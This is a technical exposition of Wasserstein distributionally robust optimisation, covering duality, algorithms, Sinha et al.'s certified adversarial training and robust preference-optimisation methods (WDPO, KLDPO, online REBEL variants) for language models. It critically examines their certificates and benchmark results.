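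For smooth losses and p > 1, a penalty on gradients is a good approximation at small radii. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, under conditions on growth and smoothness,

worst-case expected loss = E_P̂[f] + ρ · E_P̂[‖∇f‖_*^q]^(1/q) + a remainder

where q = p/(p − 1) and the remainder vanishes faster than ρ. The squared error shows the size of the remainder. With root mean squared error e, the exact value (e + ρ‖w‖_*)² equals e² + 2ρe‖w‖_* + ρ²‖w‖_*². The gradient penalty supplies the middle term and misses the last, so here it is an underestimate and does not bound the worst case from above. It can also make a convex training problem non-convex. The exact worst-case loss stays convex in w whenever f is, since it is a supremum of convex functions.

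### Hard inner maximisations

Convexity in z helps when the support is all of R^m but is an obstacle when the support is bounded. For example, a convex function on a cube attains its maximum at a corner, and a cube in m dimensions has 2^m corners.

A reduction from the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, shows that this can be a real barrier. Take a graph with m nodes, give each node u a coordinate z_u between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the sum of (z_u − z_v)² over all edges. At a corner of the cube [0, 1]^m, every node has the value 0 or 1, and the loss counts the edges whose ends differ. The largest such count is the maximum cut. With a single data point and a radius at least as large as the diameter of the cube, the worst-case expected loss equals this maximum. Solving the dual is no easier, because λ = 0 is optimal and φ_0 is the same maximum.

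Whether the dual becomes a finite convex program depends on the shape of the support as well as the loss. If the support is an ellipsoid instead of a cube, p = 2 and the distance is Euclidean, then even a quadratic loss that is neither convex nor concave gives one. The constraint for the i-th example requires the quadratic function s_i + λ‖z − ẑ_i‖² − f(z) to be non-negative wherever a second quadratic function, which describes the ellipsoid, is at most zero. The S-lemma, which Kuhn and colleagues use for sets of distributions with given moments, replaces this condition with one extra variable and one requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite. The lemma does not cover a cube, because it allows only one quadratic constraint on z and a cube has 2m linear ones.

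Logistic regression lies between these extremes. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues report that it becomes intractable on a compact support, although a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can still solve it efficiently. Part of the reason is that the loss depends on x only through the single number w·x. For fixed w and a convex support, one can use convex optimisation to find the shortest move to each value of w·x, then search over those values.

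For 0-1 losses, the difficulty arises when the decision w varies. Suppose a system fails when z violates at least one of K strict linear inequalities. The distance from ẑ_i to failure is then the smallest of its distances to K half-spaces. For p = 1 and a polyhedral support, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compute the worst-case failure probability with a convex program, which is linear for the 1-norm and the max-norm. If the inequalities depend on w, the program contains products of unknowns and is no longer convex.

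A single safety condition w·z < b shows where integer variables come from. Let the support be R^m and p = 1, and require the worst-case failure probability to be at most β. By the earlier criterion, moving the nearest fraction β of the mass into failure must cost at least ρ. With the slack m_i = b − w·ẑ_i, the requirement becomes

βT − (1/N) Σ r_i ≥ ρ‖w‖_* for some T ≥ 0 and r_i ≥ 0

where each example must satisfy either r_i ≥ T − m_i or r_i ≥ T. The second option is for examples that already fail. Everything except this choice is convex in w, b, T and the r_i. A solver can represent the choice with one variable per example that must be 0 or 1, which gives a mixed-integer program with N such variables and, in the worst case, up to 2^N combinations to examine. Insisting on r_i ≥ T − m_i for every example restores convexity. The resulting decisions still meet the safety requirement, but they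 may be more cautious than necessary.

### Faster algorithms for the convex cases

A finite convex program can still be slow to solve. Chen and colleagues observe that the standard reformulations add many auxiliary variables and difficult conic constraints, which can make even moderately sized problems hard for general-purpose solvers. Their 2026 method avoids the large program when the loss is a maximum of finitely many functions, each convex in w and concave in z, and the transport cost is convex in the destination.

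For fixed w, the method divides the transport budget among the examples. Let v_i(t) be the largest expected loss that the adversary can reach from ẑ_i at an average transport cost of t, when splitting is allowed. The worst case is the maximum of the average of v_i(t_i), subject to the average of the t_i being at most ρ^p. Each v_i is concave, so this is a concave maximisation with one unknown per example. An oracle, meaning a subroutine called on request, solves the remaining small problems, each of which involves one example and one piece of the loss. The number of oracle calls grows only like a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

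To train w, the method alternates between the two sides. In each round it computes a nearly worst distribution P for the current w, then takes a gradient step that lowers the expected loss under P. This works because the worst-case loss F(w) is convex. If P is a worst case at w, then for any other parameters w′,

F(w′) ≥ E_P[f(w′, Z)] ≥ F(w) + E_P[∇f(w, Z)]·(w′ − w)

where the gradient is with respect to w. The average gradient under P is therefore a valid descent direction for the robust problem, in the sense that subgradient methods require.

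Chen and colleagues prove that O(1/ε²) rounds suffice for an error of ε, so ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times as many rounds. The method is appealing because each round takes little computation and it returns an approximate worst-case distribution along with the parameters. In their experiments, it significantly outperformed reformulations run on state-of-the-art solvers.

First-order methods can also solve the dual, and some are specialised for logistic regression and support vector machines. A stochastic version draws one example, finds the maximiser z_i in φ_λ(ẑ_i), and updates w and λ. The gradient with respect to w is that of the loss at z_i, and the gradient with respect to λ is ρ^p − d(ẑ_i, z_i)^p. A descent step therefore raises λ when d(ẑ_i, z_i)^p exceeds ρ^p and lowers it when d(ẑ_i, z_i)^p is smaller. The computation per step does not depend on N, which suits large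 data sets, but λ must stay above the growth rate κ, and z_i must be a global maximiser or close to one. Concave pieces make it possible to find such a z_i, because any local maximum of a concave function on a convex support is global.

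## What does the dual contribute to training neural networks and language models?

The loss of a neural network is generally neither concave in its input z nor convex in its parameters w, so the exact finite programs do not apply. The duality theorem still holds because it requires neither property. One can still run the stochastic method for the dual, but without its usual guarantees. This method alternates between searching for a point z with a high penalised value and updating w on it. The search is usually gradient ascent from the training example ẑ, and λ can be updated in each round or left fixed.

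The step in w treats z as a constant, although the best z depends on w. This is correct when z is an exact maximiser, because a small change in z then has no first-order effect on the penalised value.

### Fixing the multiplier

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, keep λ fixed. They typically use squared distance as the transport cost and choose w to minimise the average of φ_λ. The adversary is then penalised for distance but has no fixed limit on it, so the radius depends on the model.

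For example, in linear regression with squared error (y − w·x)², an adversary that may change only the features moves a data point with residual r by r‖w‖/(λ − ‖w‖²). With r = 1 and λ = 4, the move is 0.33 for ‖w‖ = 1 and 4.9 for ‖w‖ = 1.9.

After training, one can measure the radius as ρ̂, the root mean square distance the points moved. Weak duality holds with equality at this radius because the moves maximise the penalised loss and use exactly the budget ρ̂². The average loss at the moved points is therefore the trained model's exact worst-case loss at radius ρ̂.

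However, the trained model need not be the best one for that radius. Suppose there are two candidate models. Model A has a nominal loss of 0.3, and the adversary can raise it by at most 0.1 per unit of budget. Model B has a nominal loss of 0, and the adversary can raise it by 1 per unit of budget until it reaches 1. At λ = 0.5, the adversary does not move the data for model A, so its penalised loss is 0.3. For model B, the adversary uses one unit of budget, so its penalised loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training therefore selects model A, with a radius of zero. At that radius, model B has the lower loss, 0 compared with 0.3.

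This can happen for a neural network, but not if the loss is convex in w and the dual objective is differentiable, because the objective is then jointly convex in w and λ. To train for a chosen radius, one has to update λ along with w, or train with several values of λ and compare the resulting models at that radius.

### Smooth losses and large penalties

The method relies on the loss being smooth in the input. Suppose its gradient in z changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

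f(z) ≤ f(ẑ) + ∇f(ẑ)·(z − ẑ) + (L/2)‖z − ẑ‖²

so the loss grows at most quadratically. With p = 2, Euclidean distance and an empirical nominal distribution, the growth rate κ is therefore at most L/2.

The same constant determines when the search for z is easy. The penalty λ‖z − ẑ‖² has curvature 2λ in every direction, and the loss curves upwards by at most L. If λ > L/2, the penalised value is strongly concave in z. It then has a single maximum on a convex data space, and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. (Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as L because they assume only that the transport cost has curvature at least 1.)

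The threshold for concavity can lie far above κ. For example, the loss 1 − cos z is bounded, so κ = 0 and the dual objective is finite for every λ. But L = 1, so the penalised value is concave everywhere only for λ ≥ 1/2. For smaller λ, an ascent may miss the maximum.

When the radius ρ is small, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus ρG, where G is the root mean square norm of the loss gradient in z. The optimal λ is the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the budget ρ², which is about G/(2ρ). It is therefore large when ρ is small, and it exceeds L/2 when ρ is below about G/L. This is why the guarantees by Sinha and colleagues cover only "small to moderate" robustness.

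Networks with ReLU activations, which output the larger of zero and their input, do not satisfy the smoothness condition. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its cross-entropy loss grows at most linearly in the input. For p = 2 this gives κ = 0, and strong duality holds with a finite value. The dual is still difficult to compute, because the gradient jumps at each kink and no finite L exists. For instance, with the loss |z| and a data point at 0, |z| − λz² has two maxima, at ±1/(2λ), and a local minimum at 0, however large λ is.

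Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations for ReLU networks is NP-hard. They recommend ELU activations instead, which remove ReLU's kink by replacing its flat part with the curve e^x − 1.

When λ is above the threshold and the loss is also smooth in w, they prove that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls like 1/√T over T steps, apart from an error due to inexact inner maximisation. This is the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. The result guarantees an approximate stationary point, not a global minimum, and its constants grow without bound as λ approaches the threshold. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

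### A certificate and its weak point

Sinha and colleagues use the dual objective, λρ² plus the average of φ_λ(ẑ_i), as a certificate of robustness. By weak duality, it bounds the worst-case loss around the sample for any λ, network and radius, and it is exact at the radius ρ̂ that the adversary reaches with multiplier λ. To cover the distribution that produced the data, they add a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N, assuming that one constant bounds the loss for all inputs and parameters. This bound holds for all w, λ and ρ at once, so it also applies to a model trained on the sample. However, they acknowledge that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses, and leave it out of their plots.

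The certificate is valid only if one computes φ_λ exactly or bounds it from above, because a search that misses the maximum gives too small a value.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is 1 − cos z and the data point is at 0, with p = 2 and ρ = 1. The worst case moves all the mass to 1 and gives a loss of 1 − cos 1, or about 0.46. At λ = 0.1, the penalised value has its maximum of about 1.18 near z = 2.6, so the correct bound is 0.1 + 1.18 = 1.28. But the gradient of the penalised value is zero at the data point, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves and returns 0 for φ_λ. The computed value is then 0.1, which is not a valid bound because it is less than a quarter of the true worst-case loss. At λ = 0.5, the penalised value is concave with its maximum at 0, so the computed bound of 0.5 is valid and only slightly too high.

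Stopping the ascent early also underestimates φ_λ, but strong concavity makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose λ > L/2 and the gradient of the penalised value has norm g at the stopping point z. Then

φ_λ(ẑ) ≤ f(z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖² + g²/(2(2λ − L))

The last term bounds how much further the penalised value can rise, given that its downward curvature is at least 2λ − L. With L = 1, λ = 1 and g = 0.1, this bound is 0.005. The correction requires a value of L that is valid at every point the adversary can reach.

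Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This does not rule out a higher maximum elsewhere. For their network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they report strong concavity for 98 per cent of the training data, so the other 2 per cent lacks even this local assurance. The MNIST certificate is therefore better read as an estimate than a proof.

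They also plot the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data. On synthetic data the two nearly coincide around ρ̂, and on MNIST the certificate stays above the worst-case test loss. But this comparison does not independently test the search, because they also estimate the worst-case test loss by solving the penalised problem, and a maximum that the search misses would lower both curves.

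### What the 2017 experiments found

In their first experiment, Sinha and colleagues drew points in the plane from a Gaussian distribution and labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, leaving a gap between the classes. About 70 per cent of the points are inside, so the robust solution should push the decision boundary outwards. A tiny ELU network trained with λ = 2 learned a roughly symmetric boundary that was further out than the ones learned by ordinary training and one-step adversarial training. With ReLU activations, the boundary also moved outwards but was lopsided.

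On MNIST, they used the penalised method with λ of about 0.37 to train a convolutional ELU network. They compared it with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training, whose perturbation size they set to the radius ρ̂ that the penalised method reached. All five networks classified at least 99 per cent of clean test images correctly. Under attacks by projected gradient ascent, all four robust methods did better than ordinary training, and the penalised method had the lowest error. It also resisted attacks measured in the max-norm, although they trained it with Euclidean distance.

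Sinha and colleagues report that their method does worse than other heuristics against large perturbations. This fits the theory, since large perturbations correspond to small values of λ, for which the inner problem may not be concave. They tested small networks against the attacks available in 2017, so their results do not show how the method would compare with current defences on large models.

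### How it differs from adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, which limits each perturbation separately. When each example can move by at most ρ, the average of the worst-case losses never exceeds the worst-case expected loss over the W_2 ball of radius ρ, so a valid W_2 certificate also covers these attacks.

A small Euclidean perturbation s raises the loss f by about ∇f·s. Under a hard limit of ρ on the perturbation's length, the best perturbation has length ρ whatever the size of the gradient. Under the penalty λ‖s‖², the best perturbation is ∇f/(2λ), so examples with larger gradients move further.

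Suppose two examples have gradients of norm 0.1 and 1, and let λ = 2.5. The penalised adversary moves them by 0.02 and 0.2, a root mean square distance of 0.142, and raises the average loss by about 0.101. An adversary who can move each example by at most 0.142 raises it by only 0.078. The penalised adversary does better because the examples share a budget, so it can move one further than the other. Penalised training therefore concentrates on examples that are easy to attack, whereas adversarial training with a hard limit also perturbs examples where this has little effect.

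Sinha and colleagues point out that the inner problem in the hard-limit version is also generally non-concave, so the usual attacks may miss the worst perturbation. Adding a penalty makes the search reliable for a range of λ, but not for every λ.

### Averages instead of maxima

A Sinkhorn ball avoids the inner maximisation. It adds an entropy term to the transport cost, as in the causal version by Zhang and Wang, so that the adversary has to spread each example over many destinations. For squared Euclidean distance, with volume as the reference measure for the entropy, the dual replaces φ_λ(ẑ) with

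λε log E[ exp( f(ẑ + ξ) / (λε) ) ]

where ε > 0 is the strength of the entropy term and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance ε/2 in each coordinate. A constant adjustment to the budget completes the formula.

In the derivation, the adversary chooses a probability density over destinations for each ẑ. The entropy term adds a penalty of λε times the divergence of this density from the reference measure. The best density is proportional to exp((f(z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖²)/(λε)), and the logarithm comes from its normalising constant. The distance term in the exponent gives the Gaussian noise. As ε tends to 0, the density concentrates around the maximisers of f(z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖², and for a continuous loss the expression converges to the original penalised loss.

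Training with this dual requires no gradient ascent in z. For each example, one draws several noise vectors, computes the loss at each noisy point and averages the exponentials of these losses. The gradient in w is a weighted average of the gradients at these points, with weights proportional to exp(f/(λε)). The method also works for ReLU networks because it does not need the loss to be smooth in z.

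As in the causal version, an exponential-moment condition replaces the growth-rate condition. It requires the expectation of exp(f/(λε)) under the noise to be finite for some λ. When the loss is z² and the transport cost is squared distance, the expectation is finite exactly when λ > 1, and 1 is also the growth rate of z² for p = 2. For the loss e^z, the expectation is infinite at every λ, and for a bounded loss it is always finite. If the transport cost is |z − ẑ| instead, the noise has exponential tails, and the expectation for z² is infinite at every λ.

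Sampling also introduces error, because the logarithm is concave and so the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. For the loss f(z) = z with the data point at 0, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the exact value of the smoothed penalised loss is 0.25, but an estimate from 1,000 draws is typically about 0.16. The exact expectation comes mainly from noise about seven standard deviations from zero, which a sample of this size almost never contains. A larger ε makes the estimate more reliable but changes the ball by spreading the mass more widely. A certificate based on a sampled average therefore needs an upper confidence bound, just as one based on an unfinished ascent needs a correction.

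### Preference data for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses. Each example contains a prompt s, a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. Let π_w(a | s) be the probability that the model gives to response a, and let π_ref be the model before this stage of training. DPO computes the margin

m = β [ log( π_w(a⁺ | s)/π_ref(a⁺ | s) ) − log( π_w(a⁻ | s)/π_ref(a⁻ | s) ) ]

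with a constant β > 0, and minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). This increases the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

The people who use a model may have different preferences from those who labelled its training data. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the average DPO loss with its worst-case value over distributions in a ball around the training distribution. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) uses a Wasserstein ball, and KLDPO uses a Kullback-Leibler ball.

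The theory assumes a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(w·ψ(s, a)) for a fixed feature vector ψ(s, a). The features have norm at most 1 and the parameters have norm at most B. If the reference model has the same form, m equals β(w − w_ref)·(ψ(s, a⁺) − ψ(s, a⁻)), which is at most 4βB in absolute value. The loss is therefore at most log(1 + e^(4βB)), or about 4.02 for β = 0.1 and B = 10. Because the loss is bounded, its growth rate is zero, and the duality theorem gives a finite value for any metric and order.

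The DPO loss can be bounded even though real language models are not log-linear in their parameters. GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise the last hidden vector before computing next-token scores, so with fixed weights these scores are bounded, and so are the log-probabilities of responses of limited length. The log-linear assumption matters more for the statistical analysis, because it makes the loss convex in w.

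That analysis also assumes coverage, meaning that the feature differences ψ(s, a⁺) − ψ(s, a⁻) vary enough in every direction under every distribution in the ball. This limits the radius, because the ball must not contain a distribution under which the two responses are always identical. Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues conclude that the error in the robust parameters falls like N^(−1/4), compared with N^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error would take 16 times as many examples instead of four times.

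The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, B = 10, a coverage constant of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N must reach about 9.5 million before the stated bound falls below 20, which is already the maximum distance between two parameter vectors of norm at most 10.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) also identifies a gap in the proof. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error for one fixed w, then apply the bound to the w that minimises the loss on the sample. That w depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for all candidate parameters at once. The same applies to λ. Sahu and Wells repair such arguments by covering the possible values of w and λ with a fine grid, which makes the dependence on the number of parameters explicit.

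### From the dual to a gradient penalty

In the WDPO algorithm, Xu and colleagues use the approximation for small radii and p = 2, which adds ρ times the root mean square norm of the input gradient to the average loss. The algorithm therefore computes neither φ_λ nor λ. They cite a result that the approximation's error is of order 1/N when the radius shrinks like 1/√N. As with squared error, the penalty can underestimate the worst case, so it is not a certificate.

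The code makes two further changes. Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, because tokens are integers and there is no gradient with respect to them. They also drop the square root, because each processor handles too few examples at a time to estimate a root mean square reliably. The penalty becomes ρ_o‖∇f‖² for each example, where ρ_o is a tuning parameter.

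They justify dropping the square root by the inequality √x < x, which holds for x > 1 but reverses for 0 < x < 1. If the root mean square gradient G is 0.1, the new penalty is a tenth of the original, and if G is 10, it is ten times as large.

In the dual, for a fixed λ and a small perturbation s, the adversary maximises ∇f·s − λ‖s‖². The maximum is ‖∇f‖²/(4λ), at s = ∇f/(2λ), and it matches the new penalty when λ = 1/(4ρ_o). The code therefore approximates the problem with a fixed multiplier, much like the method by Sinha and colleagues but without the inner search. The reported settings ρ_o = 0.005 and 0.01 correspond to λ = 50 and 25. Although ρ_o appears in place of a radius in the formula, the actual radius is about 2ρ_oG and changes as the model trains.

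### Results under changed preferences

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences based on a mixture of a classifier's scores for fear (weight 0.9) and anger (weight 0.1). As they shifted the weights towards anger at evaluation, ordinary DPO lost much of its performance, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable and did better. DPO was best when the evaluation weights were close to the training weights.

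They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs of quality scores from a reward model and evaluated it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods outperformed DPO on all five.

The third experiment used the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, as ranked by the reward model, and tested the trained models on six standard benchmarks. The table gives the accuracies. Where there were several robust settings, it shows the one that scored best on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

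| Llama model | Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO, stopped early | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B | WDPO | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B | KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
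| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B | KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

WDPO improves instruction following by 0.04 and 0.07, but changes the other scores by at most 0.02. Since Xu and colleagues give no error bars, these smaller differences may be noise. KLDPO has larger gains, though at 8B it loses 0.08 on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The 8B DPO baseline looks weak on mathematics, where it scores lower than the 1B model, which may explain part of KLDPO's gain there. There is no WDPO result at 8B because calculating two gradients per step was too computationally demanding.

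### Does distance between embeddings describe the shift?

A Wasserstein ball protects against a shift only if the new distribution is close to the old one in the chosen metric. In the emotion and reward-model experiments, the shift changes which response a user prefers. For DPO this means swapping a⁺ and a⁻, which is usually a long move in embedding space because each response has to become the other. The gradient penalty accounts only for small moves. WDPO's better results under changed preferences are therefore not evidence that the new distribution lay inside its ball. The penalty may instead have kept the model from fitting the training preferences too closely.

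Assigning a transport cost to swapping the two responses would describe such a shift more directly. A swap raises the DPO loss by exactly the margin m, since log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m. If a swap has transport cost b, the adversary gains m − λb, as with label flips in logistic regression, and so would swap the pairs with the largest margins first. A Kullback-Leibler ball can also represent some changes of preference by giving more weight to examples in which the minority view prevailed. This may partly explain KLDPO's good results, although the benchmarks do not isolate that effect.

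Embedding distance has other limitations as a model of changes in text. Most points between two token embeddings do not correspond to any token, so the adversary can use inputs that no user could type. Inserting "not" into a response can reverse its meaning while barely changing most of its embeddings. Xu and colleagues measured rewards after a shift but not the transport distance, so their experiments cannot show whether any particular radius is appropriate.

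### Robust training on the model's own responses

DPO uses a fixed set of responses. Sahu and Wells develop an online version in which the current model generates new ones in each round. It builds on REBEL, a method that fits changes in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward. For two responses a_1 and a_2 to the same prompt, the loss is

( (1/η)[ log( π_w(a_1)/π_t(a_1) ) − log( π_w(a_2)/π_t(a_2) ) ] − [ r(a_1) − r(a_2) ] )²

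where π_t is the model at the start of round t, r is the reward and η is a step size. In each round, they minimise the worst-case expectation of this loss over a ball around the distribution of the new responses.

The growth condition again holds because the loss is bounded. The models are log-linear, as before, and the reward is linear in features of norm at most 1, with coefficients of norm at most F. The first bracket, including the factor 1/η, is then at most 4B/η in absolute value, and the reward difference is at most 2F, so the loss is at most (4B/η + 2F)².

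This bound requires the reward difference to remain a function of the prompt and the responses. Sahu and Wells define the data space so that the reward difference can be any real number and can include noise. If the adversary could also change this difference freely, with distance proportional to the size of the change, the worst-case squared loss would again be infinite for p = 1 and finite for p = 2.

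Replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss improves the constants. The curvature of the logistic loss can fall exponentially as βB grows, and in the example with β = 0.1 and B = 10 it is only about 0.018β² per unit of squared feature difference. The curvature of the squared loss is 2/η² for all parameter values.

Sahu and Wells first prove that the squared parameter error is of order √(d/N), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. They then improve this to d/N, the rate of non-robust training. The faster rate requires more assumptions, including a bounded range for the optimal λ, measurable choices of the worst-case points, and gradients that vary regularly with λ. Coverage must now hold in every round, which becomes harder as the model's output distribution narrows, because two responses sampled from it may then be nearly the same.

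Their Wasserstein algorithm again uses a gradient penalty, so they use strong duality in the statistical proof and not to compute φ_λ. Their chi-squared-ball version, which reweights the data much as a Kullback-Leibler ball does, instead solves a one-dimensional dual during training.

Sahu and Wells repeat the emotion and reward-model experiments and add a test on a separate dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, without further training on it. They report that their methods outperform earlier robust and non-robust methods across model sizes, amounts of data and unseen mixtures of preferences.
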